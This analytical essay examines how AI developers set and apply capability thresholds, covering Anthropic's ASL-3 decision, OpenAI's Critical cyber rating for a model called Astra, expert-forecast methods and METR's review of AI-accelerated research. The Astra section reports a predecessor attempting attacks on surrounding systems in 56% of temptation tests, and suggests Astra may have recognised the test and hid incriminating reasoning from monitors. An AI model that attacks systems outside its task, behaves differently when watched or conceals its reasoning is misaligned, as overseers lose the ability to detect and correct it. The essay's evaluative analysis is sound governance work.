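Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached its threshold for known weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. The company called the step precautionary and provisional, and did not claim to have shown that Opus 4 was over the threshold.

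The planning trial described earlier, in which Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 fell just short of Anthropic's lower limit of 2.8, shows why a guard band was needed. If the margins of 11 to 13 points around each group's average are 95% intervals, the true ratio could have been from about 1.5 to 4.2. To rule out a ratio of 2.8 with 95% one-sided confidence, Anthropic would have needed a measured ratio of about 1.8 or less. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 met that requirement narrowly, at 1.70, and Anthropic released it under its ordinary safeguards. Both decisions are consistent with this calculation, though Anthropic did not present them as the result of it.

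The ASL-3 protections include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic had reported that an earlier version of the filters raised the share of ordinary requests refused by only 0.38 percentage points but increased computing costs by about 24%.

Critics mainly objected that Anthropic had made its security standard easier to meet just before applying it. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protecting the model from sophisticated insiders, such as its own employees. Anthropic argued that the danger from known weapons came mostly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and much less from the few employees who could steal the model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research welcomed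 the protections but objected to the late change. Anthropic's argument about insiders may be correct, but the company had an obvious motive to accept it with the release only days away.

Anthropic has kept the protections for later models and promises in its current policy to maintain or improve them. It never established whether Opus 4 itself was over the threshold, so nobody knows whether that model needed them.

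### Astra

OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

By September 1, OpenAI had stronger evidence. It did not trust the perfect score on ExploitBench, so it had built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra turned these into working attacks much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

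OpenAI's security experts also set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the computer of anyone who opened a certain file. In the operating system, it found a way to give an ordinary user account full control. Astra then became the first model OpenAI designated as Critical.

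This evidence does not fully meet the definition, which refers to flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened systems. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI seems to have accepted strong evidence rather than wait for complete proof, which is reasonable when the threshold is meant to get safeguards in place before an attack.

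OpenAI acknowledged that the precautions caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", on top of the computing power for monitoring. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, and many of these jobs were still waiting on August 18. It also held back its largest training run until August 28. However, the Hugging Face intrusion had already led the company to tighten security and pause some training, so it isn't clear how much of the cost and delay came from the doubts about Astra.

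The precautions also burdened users. When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. It warned that the safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also conceded the limits would delay some of the work businesses and agencies do to fix their own weaknesses.

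Outside reaction to the August decision focused on how unusual it was. OpenAI may have been the first frontier company to commit to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Later critics mostly accepted the Critical designation but doubted that OpenAI had good enough evidence to call Astra safe to release. They also pointed out that OpenAI had begun training a stronger model before it released Astra, which made the pause look short.

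OpenAI's own results give some support to the doubts about the release. In tests that tempted a model to attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. This makes it harder to tell which explanation is right, and it weakens the monitoring that OpenAI relies on as a safeguard.

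### Whether wide margins cause needless measures

A guard band always catches some harmless cases. In another example in JCGM 106, 90 of every 100 resistors a factory makes meet the specification. Inspecting them with a guard band reduces the share of faulty resistors among those shipped from 10% to about 1%, but the inspectors reject 16 of every 100, 7 of which are fine.

The same happens with the 200-question test. A model with a true rate of 40% would score 44% or lower about nine times in ten, so the margin would seldom delay it. A model with a true rate of 45%, which is also below the cut-off, would score above 44%, and so fail, nearly six times in ten. Adding a 10-point allowance for elicitation would make it fail almost every time. If the safeguards block defenders as well as attackers, much of the harm falls on people who might have used the model to fix their systems.

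The objection is weaker for AI than for resistors because AI models keep improving. A wrongly rejected resistor would have worked for years. But if a developer wrongly restricts a model just below a threshold, the developer's next model will probably exceed that threshold, so the main effect is that the safeguards were built a few months early. The early start may even help, since filters and secure test environments take a long time to build. This reasoning does not apply when the threshold itself is in the wrong place. With Anthropic's early threshold for autonomous replication, for example, a margin would only have brought forward measures that the company later decided it did not need.

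Underestimating a model can also cause harm. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had left monitoring off in the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion because it underestimated what the model could do. A wider margin would have meant monitoring tests that mostly turned out to be harmless. Without monitoring, OpenAI missed the attack and then had to pause some of its training.

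Developers can also make false alarms less disruptive by matching the precaution to the evidence. After a result in the grey zone, they could test further and take light, reversible measures, leaving more burdensome ones until the result is confirmed, much as laboratories do with nandrolone. OpenAI partly did this with Astra, tightening internal controls in August while it gathered the evidence for its September decision. Anthropic chose a lighter measure for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when crossing its threshold for automated AI research was becoming hard to rule out. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, and had already promised one for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

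A provisional safeguard can easily become permanent, because someone has to decide to remove it and may later regret doing so. If provisional safeguards always become permanent, "cannot rule out" has the same effect as "has reached", and developers have less reason to find out which is true. A developer could avoid this by stating, when it imposes a safeguard, which test results would lead it to lift the safeguard and by what date it will have them.

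## Expert judgement, forecasts and risk models

The formulas for guard bands take the cut-off score as given. If no outcomes or trials can justify the choice of score, the developer has to ask experts. Examiners have long faced this problem, because every licensing exam needs a pass mark and there is seldom any record of the harm done by people who scored one point below it.

### The Angoff procedure

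Many examiners set pass marks with a method that the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of judges first agrees on a description of the borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each judge then estimates the probability that such a candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of a judge's probabilities is the score that judge expects from a borderline candidate, and the average of these sums across judges becomes the pass mark. In most versions, the judges then discuss their disagreements, look at how real candidates did, and revise their estimates.

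The crossword developer has defined its capability threshold in words, as the point at which a complete beginner can finish a prize grid in an evening with the model's help. The borderline candidate is a model that only just makes this possible. Two crossword setters and a former cheat estimate how likely such a model is to solve each of five clues.

| Clue | First setter | Second setter | Cheat | Average |
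|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Hidden word | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Double definition | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| One word inside another | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Pun | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Expected score | 3.65 | 3.90 | 2.95 | 3.50 |

The panel expects a borderline model to solve 3.5 of the five clues, or 70%. If the other clues are similar, the cut-off on the fifty-clue test is 35.

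In the discussion, the cheat points out that a beginner doesn't need every answer from the model, because the letters from solved clues help with the rest. The setters, who had imagined too strong a model, lower their totals to 3.35 and 3.45. The cheat stays at 2.95, and the cut-off falls to between 32 and 33 clues. The standard error from the judges' disagreement also falls, from about 2.8 clues to 1.5, but part of that drop may be only because the setters deferred to the cheat.

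A panel could set a cut-off for OpenAI's High level for biology in the same way. It would imagine a model that can only just give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" and estimate that model's chance of answering each VCT question correctly. The resulting cut-off would depend on what a novice needs, whereas Anthropic's 22.1% depends on what the average virologist knows.

The method would be less reliable for AI than for exams. Examiners have usually taught or worked with borderline candidates, but nobody has knowingly worked with a borderline model. A model that fails easy questions may also answer hard ones, so the judges may be picturing different borderline models. Judges in ordinary exams tend to underestimate the difficulty of hard questions and overestimate that of easy ones, which is why panels look at real results. The results of earlier models would help with this only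 if someone knew which of those models were close to the threshold.

### What experts agree on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of expert opinion on AI thresholds. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative ran it with the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Academia, government, companies and civil society each accounted for between a fifth and just over a quarter of the participants. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

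Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They strongly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

Respondents disagreed most about whether to define some thresholds by the computing power used in training, and almost as much about whether a capability threshold should decide when to pause development. On average, company respondents were neutral about tying capability thresholds to risk (−0.08), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.70).

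Respondents had no clear favourite among the ways to justify a risk threshold. Expert opinion scored 0.63, limits from other industries 0.61, and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. For capability thresholds, they preferred models of how harm could happen (1.05) to uplift trials (0.61). They were neutral (0.00) on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because they distrusted current risk estimates.

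The survey covered how to set thresholds but not where to set them. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it also didn't cover whether thresholds are a good idea, which some respondents doubted.

### Forecasts of biological risk

Forecasters can supply the numbers missing from the survey. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the VCT. That increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year.

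The experts also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders, which would remove almost 90% of the risk added by AI. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the scenario with safeguards also required frontier models to be proprietary, so the 0.4% estimate does not cover models that anyone can download.

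Most of the forecasters expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. If the experts' answers are taken literally, they should then have raised their estimate of the yearly risk to 1.5%.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed a later panel of 30 top forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results of the 2025 laboratory trial were known. The panel's median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. Its members were not the same people as the first panel's, and some may not have known about o3's score. Still, a company that had set its threshold using the first panel's answers would have acted on a fivefold rise in risk that the second panel apparently didn't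 think had happened.

The second panel also disagreed widely. A quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, so the middle half of the estimates spanned a 200-fold range.

The laboratory trial tested the panel's forecasts. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would finish the core tasks, and 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%, and the generalist forecasters were closest, at 16%, though the groups were too small to rule out chance. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, their median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

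Parry and colleagues also asked what a future trial would imply. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median risk would be 0.7%. This fivefold uplift would slightly more than double the risk. The increase would be less than fivefold because the total risk also includes laboratory accidents, and because attackers face obstacles that the trial would not cover.

### Splitting a harm into steps

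A risk model splits the harm into steps, and experts estimate the probability of each one. Readers can then see how the experts arrived at their estimate, which they would have to guess from a single overall probability. This approach could fill a gap that *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) identifies in cybersecurity, where no benchmark has scores linked to a concrete threat such as autonomous ransomware. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses expert estimates in this way for power plants.

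SaferAI has built the most detailed models for AI misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the harm per success. The formula for turning uplift into risk is the same, except that it combines the first two factors into the number of attempts.

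Murray and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each step, assuming that every step has to succeed. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They first estimate each factor without AI, using incident data and expert review. Experts then estimate how the factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. The Angoff procedure works in the opposite direction, from a real-world ability to a test score.

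To estimate losses from ransomware attacks on small companies, researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert made 50 estimates, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. A computer simulation repeatedly drew values from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplied them together, producing a spread of possible losses for each level of AI ability. A developer with a limit on losses could set its cut-off at the hardest benchmark task for which the estimated loss stays within that limit.

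Experts would need months to make thousands of such estimates, so for the other risk models Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. On the ransomware model, where both groups gave answers, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate, so a cut-off based on the simulated experts would be much more permissive. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on any of their exact figures yet.

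### How errors multiply

Suppose that stealing a crossword prize takes four steps. A cheat has to get past the chatbot's filters (50%), finish the grid (40%), send it in before anyone else (25%), and get through a phone call in which the newspaper asks the winner to explain a clue (40%). The chance of doing all four is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 2%

With 100 would-be cheats a year, the newspaper would lose two prizes, which is over its limit of one.

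If every true probability is a quarter higher than the estimate, the chance of success is 4.9%. If every estimate is a quarter too high, the chance is 0.8%, and the loss is within the limit. An error of this size would be unremarkable at any single step, but together the errors produce a sixfold range. Independent errors would partly cancel, and the result would typically be between about 1.3% and 3.1%. Experts who have read the same papers are likely to err in the same direction, which is more dangerous.

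The structure of the chain can be wrong too. Multiplying the four figures is valid only if each one applies to people who have completed the earlier steps. If the same clever people tend to succeed at every step, the true chance could be as high as 25%, the lowest figure in the chain. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for each probability given that the previous step succeeded. The chain can also omit retries or obstacles. A cheat who can make five independent attempts at the filters will get past them 97% of the time instead of 50%, so leaving out retries makes the risk look too low, while leaving out an obstacle makes it look too high.

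Uncertainty also grows along the chain in real models. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models epidemics caused by individuals or groups of up to five people. Its threshold required both a trial in which AI raised science graduates' success at making a virus by 10 percentage points and AI-assisted attack plans that a panel of judges found satisfactory. Righetti estimated that crossing this threshold would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1% (0.15% to 13%). Six experts and five top forecasters reviewed the model and gave median estimates of 0.1% before and 0.6% after. Their typical range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of people able to make a virus, 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and 1,000 for the expected deaths.

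The inputs also amplify each other's effects. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only the share who try rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A company that studies whether its model makes people more capable, but not whether it makes more of them try, could miss most of the risk.

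### How far to trust the estimates

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Checking this for rare events takes far too long. If the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of a century without one is 74%, and if the risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 22%. So even a hundred years of observation might not show which of the first panel's two figures was closer to the true risk.

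Even a forecast of a likely event can be hard to score. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack in the next five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in truck bombs in 2007, so whether such an attack occurred depends on whether those bombings count.

The best available check on risk forecasts is how well people answer related questions with known answers. Forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test, and then expected it to help novices in a laboratory trial far more than it did. These errors went in opposite directions, so there is no simple correction. The 15 people who did best on the questions about the trial gave a final median risk estimate of 0.10%, half that of the whole panel. That might justify giving them more weight, but the difference is small compared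 with the 200-fold gap between estimates within the panel.

Similar answers from different studies are weaker support than they seem. Righetti also co-wrote the 2025 forecasting study, and the five forecasters who reviewed the model had taken part in that study. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended them for the quality of their answers, and Righetti did not know their views beforehand. The reviewers also read a draft containing Righetti's estimates before giving their own, which could have anchored them. Righetti accepts this risk in order to give them more information. The larger study avoided it by not showing its panel any such estimates.

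Discussion has a similar drawback. The second panel's answers moved much closer together in the follow-up, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the trial results. The new agreement may have come partly from the evidence and partly from a wish to conform.

Experts may also have a stake in the answer. A company's staff have a reason to find a low risk, while people who work on biosecurity or sell protection against hackers have a reason to find a high one. Cisco and Irregular, two of the organisations whose staff contributed to SaferAI's models, have security businesses. Their estimates may still be right, and it would be hard to find people who know enough about cyberattacks but don't work in the field. Medical panels have the same difficulty with experts who have industry ties. But a developer that picks its own judges can influence the cut-off without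 changing any of their answers, which is a good reason to let someone else pick them.

### What numbers reveal

Numerical estimates have many weaknesses, but they reveal disagreements among experts that verbal descriptions would hide. Two forecasters who put the risk of an epidemic at 0.005% and 1% could agree that AI might "significantly" increase it. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, cites the objection that reasonable observers could differ on what "meaningfully improved assistance" meant in OpenAI's 2023 framework.

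Murray and colleagues defend their figures mainly by arguing that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. In the review of Righetti's model, some participants' ranges for the same input did not overlap. Researchers can use such disagreements to decide which questions to study next, and someone who objects to the final figure can change one input and see whether it matters. Numbers also expose mistakes that would go unnoticed in a written opinion that AI poses a "moderate" risk. One of SaferAI's nine experts gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure without it, and seems to have overlooked the starting value.

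Rough numbers can be enough for a decision when the limit is strict. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1,200 times the British nuclear limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 100 or more. That limit applies to accidents at a single site, so the comparison is loose, but even if the forecasters overestimated the rise a hundredfold, it would still be 12 times the limit. If a regulator would accept an added risk of 1% a year, the same forecasts would be too rough to show whether the model was over the limit.

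People may repeat a panel's median estimate, such as "five times the risk", without mentioning that its members differed greatly, because a single number is easier to remember. A developer that uses expert judgement should therefore publish every judge's estimate next to the average. Readers could then see whether an average cut-off of 35 clues came from three judges who all said about 35, or from one who said 20 and two who said 42 and 43.

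## Case report on Anthropic's threshold for doubled AI progress

To tell whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, Anthropic has to know how fast progress would be without AI's help. Nobody can observe that pace any more, because the company's researchers no longer work without AI. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. Much of the argument over the following months was about whether the speedup was slightly below or slightly above twofold. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

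### What has to double

The doubling must hold against both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest pace it has sustained without them over at least three model generations. The company need only "observe or expect" the doubling. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or higher general productivity, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers would also meet the threshold, but Anthropic does not think it is close to having one.

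Growth in AI capabilities multiplies from year to year, so comparing two paces means comparing logarithms:

ratio of paces = log(growth in a year now) / log(growth in a baseline year)

In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so together they grow ninefold. Doubled progress would be 81-fold growth in a year, since log 81 / log 9 = 2.

Doubling progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. If computing power still only tripled in that 81-fold year, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, efficiency would be improving three times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar calculation and then estimates how much extra labour that would take. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and in a simple economic model where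 labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate would take nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, with wide uncertainty, because ideas get harder to find.

Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) had used that figure to estimate the change in researchers' output. Coding is only part of research, but every model Kwa tried gave an uplift of more than two. In Cotra's model, an uplift of two would speed up discovery by a factor of 1.4 and raise the overall pace in the policy's example by a factor of only 1.2. Anthropic's researchers could therefore be much more productive while the company was still well short of its threshold.

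### How the definition changed

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into two levels, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically speeding up the growth of effective compute. Version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite from February 2026, covered automated research in any field where rapid progress could be dangerous. Anthropic still tests only AI research, which it finds easier to assess than other fields.

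Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic changed how it would judge whether a model had reached the threshold. It said the revision was mostly clarification but included "some substantive changes" to match what it had meant.

In version 3.4, in July, Anthropic decided that AI would not meet the threshold if it only offset a slowdown from other causes. Suppose easy ideas are running out, so that progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, but AI restores the old pace. AI has then doubled progress compared with a world without it, but the observed trend is unchanged. Anthropic reasoned that this trend might continue if other factors kept offsetting AI's contribution, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement.

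This makes the threshold easier to check, because the company can look up its past pace but can only guess at the pace it would have had without AI. It also makes the threshold a weaker warning, because in the example AI is already responsible for half of the progress, and the pace could rise quickly if the other factors stopped getting worse. The change took effect a week before July 15, the cutoff date for model coverage in Anthropic's next risk report. Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard shortly before applying it to Claude Opus 4. This time there is no sign that the change altered the result, since the pace estimated in August had visibly increased.

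Anthropic says in the same revision that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### The February risk report

In its first risk report under the new policy, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but thought the evidence did not establish it. Much of the case rested on a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

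A more basic objection was that Anthropic had looked for full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before reaching that point. METR asked for better surveys and for evidence that would give earlier warning.

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the published evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6's release, including its own test results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic also gave METR unpublished material for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The February report's conclusion was therefore probably right, but the report gave readers little reason to believe it.

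### Just under two

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Anthropic now relied more on measures of pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company said publicly that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, though it thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

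The private version was less reassuring. It put Anthropic's central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

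METR was right about that. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who hears "less than two" could reasonably imagine 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

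### METR's own estimate

On the same day, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

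The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, which put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. It then compared how fast scores rose before and since October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to earlier |
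|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include and how to build the scale. Going from 150 to 160 on an index is as much progress as going from 140 to 150 only if a point means the same at both levels, which depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Changing this assumption moved the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Blood glucose does not have this problem, because a millimole is the same amount at any level.

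METR's judgement of "about twice" also rested on other evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted from public view a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, though they could say where a redaction mattered to a conclusion. The evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

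Staff who answered informal Slack polls estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The estimate is close to Cotra's figure of ten, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, and METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey in February.

### How much depends on the baseline

The ratio of 1.97 is the current pace divided by a baseline pace, so any error in the baseline causes an error in the ratio. The table applies this ratio to the policy's example of ninefold growth in a year, not to Anthropic's real growth rates. At 1.97 times that pace, a year would bring about 76-fold growth, compared with 81-fold at double the pace.

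| Baseline pace | Growth in a baseline year | Ratio implied by 76-fold growth now |
|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 7.2-fold | 2.19 |
| As estimated | 9-fold | 1.97 |
| 10% higher | 11.2-fold | 1.79 |

A baseline only 1.5% lower would bring the ratio to two, and nobody knows the baseline that precisely. Suppose a company's index score rose by 10 points a year, and the company measured three models, six months apart, each with a standard error of one point. The slope of the line fitted to those scores would have a standard error of 1.4 points a year, or 14% of the annual rise.

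Using the fastest past stretch as the baseline biases it upward. A company that estimates the pace over several stretches and picks the highest estimate will tend to pick one inflated by chance errors, which makes the threshold harder to reach. METR's comparison could err in the opposite direction because its baseline is the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a fairly slow stretch for Anthropic. The ratio might be lower than 1.9 if the baseline were the fastest sustained stretch in that period.

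The speedup in late 2025 causes a further difficulty, because any part of it not due to AI belongs in the baseline. METR's rough figures are a doubled pace, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase. If the contributions simply add up, progress without AI would now be running at 1.2 times its old pace, and the actual pace would be 1.67 times that, not twice. The pace would have to reach 2.4 times the old one to be double what Anthropic would expect without AI.

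This may be part of why readers of the same report disagree. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, based on a comparison with the earlier pace. Someone who gives more weight to the pace Anthropic would now expect without AI could accept all of METR's estimates and still conclude that it has not.

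### What Anthropic told investors in November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn and described the threshold in its prospectus. Zinner compared the versions. In the original filing of October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

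The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, was dated the day before. In it, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The two statements are compatible. The system card covers one model, while the prospectus covers a trend across several models, including some that do not exist yet. The policy's words "observe or expect" also allow Anthropic to count a doubling that it only forecasts, and it could forecast one even if the observed pace were less than double the old one. For example, if Anthropic's pace had risen steadily over the year from its old level to 2.8 times that level, the average for the year would be 1.9 times the old level, and the company would have good reason to expect more than double from then on.

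Waiting for the observed figure has a drawback, because Anthropic says that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time they show a speedup, the resulting models are already helping to build the next ones. Relying on a forecast also has a drawback, because outsiders cannot check it. Zinner points out that forecasts for future models were among the material METR could not pass on, and that Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

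It is also unclear what follows if Anthropic has met the threshold only through expected models. The full external review required for heavily redacted reports applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past this threshold, so Anthropic could argue that no existing model is highly capable and that the requirement does not apply yet. Another part of the policy does cover future models. If Anthropic will "imminently" have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether this commitment applies. In the November 10 filing, it said that it was still evaluating the implications.

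### What a guard band would have required

METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to a standard error of roughly 16%. Under the guard-band method described earlier, Anthropic would need an estimate below about 1.5 to rule out a doubling with 95% one-sided confidence, and above about 2.6 to establish one. The 1.97 implied by the August report and METR's 1.9 are both well inside this grey zone. If the policy called for safeguards whenever a doubling could not be ruled out, Anthropic would have had to treat the threshold as reached by August at the latest.

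The choice of analysis matters more than the statistical error. If METR's wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 is used as the interval, the level that rules out a doubling falls to about 1.3. A margin that wide could trigger the safeguards in any year when research happened to go well.

Acting in August would have had a limited effect, most clearly on external review. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include ambitious security projects, systematic alignment assessments, internal teams that find more ways around its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do, and records of all critical AI development, which AI would search for problems. The company describes goals like these as public targets, not hard commitments, and it had already invited METR in. METR reviewed only the section on automated research, and its review appeared twelve weeks after the report. If the August report had counted as covering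 a highly capable model and as significantly redacted, outside reviewers would have had to examine every section, and Anthropic would have had to ask them for public comments within 30 days.

Anthropic notes in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards, which would work something like a guard band. For example, an estimate of 1.5 could require an external review, and an estimate of two could require the full set of measures. This would suit a quantity this hard to measure much better than a single threshold at two, where a small change in the baseline can decide the result.

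### Objections to the redactions

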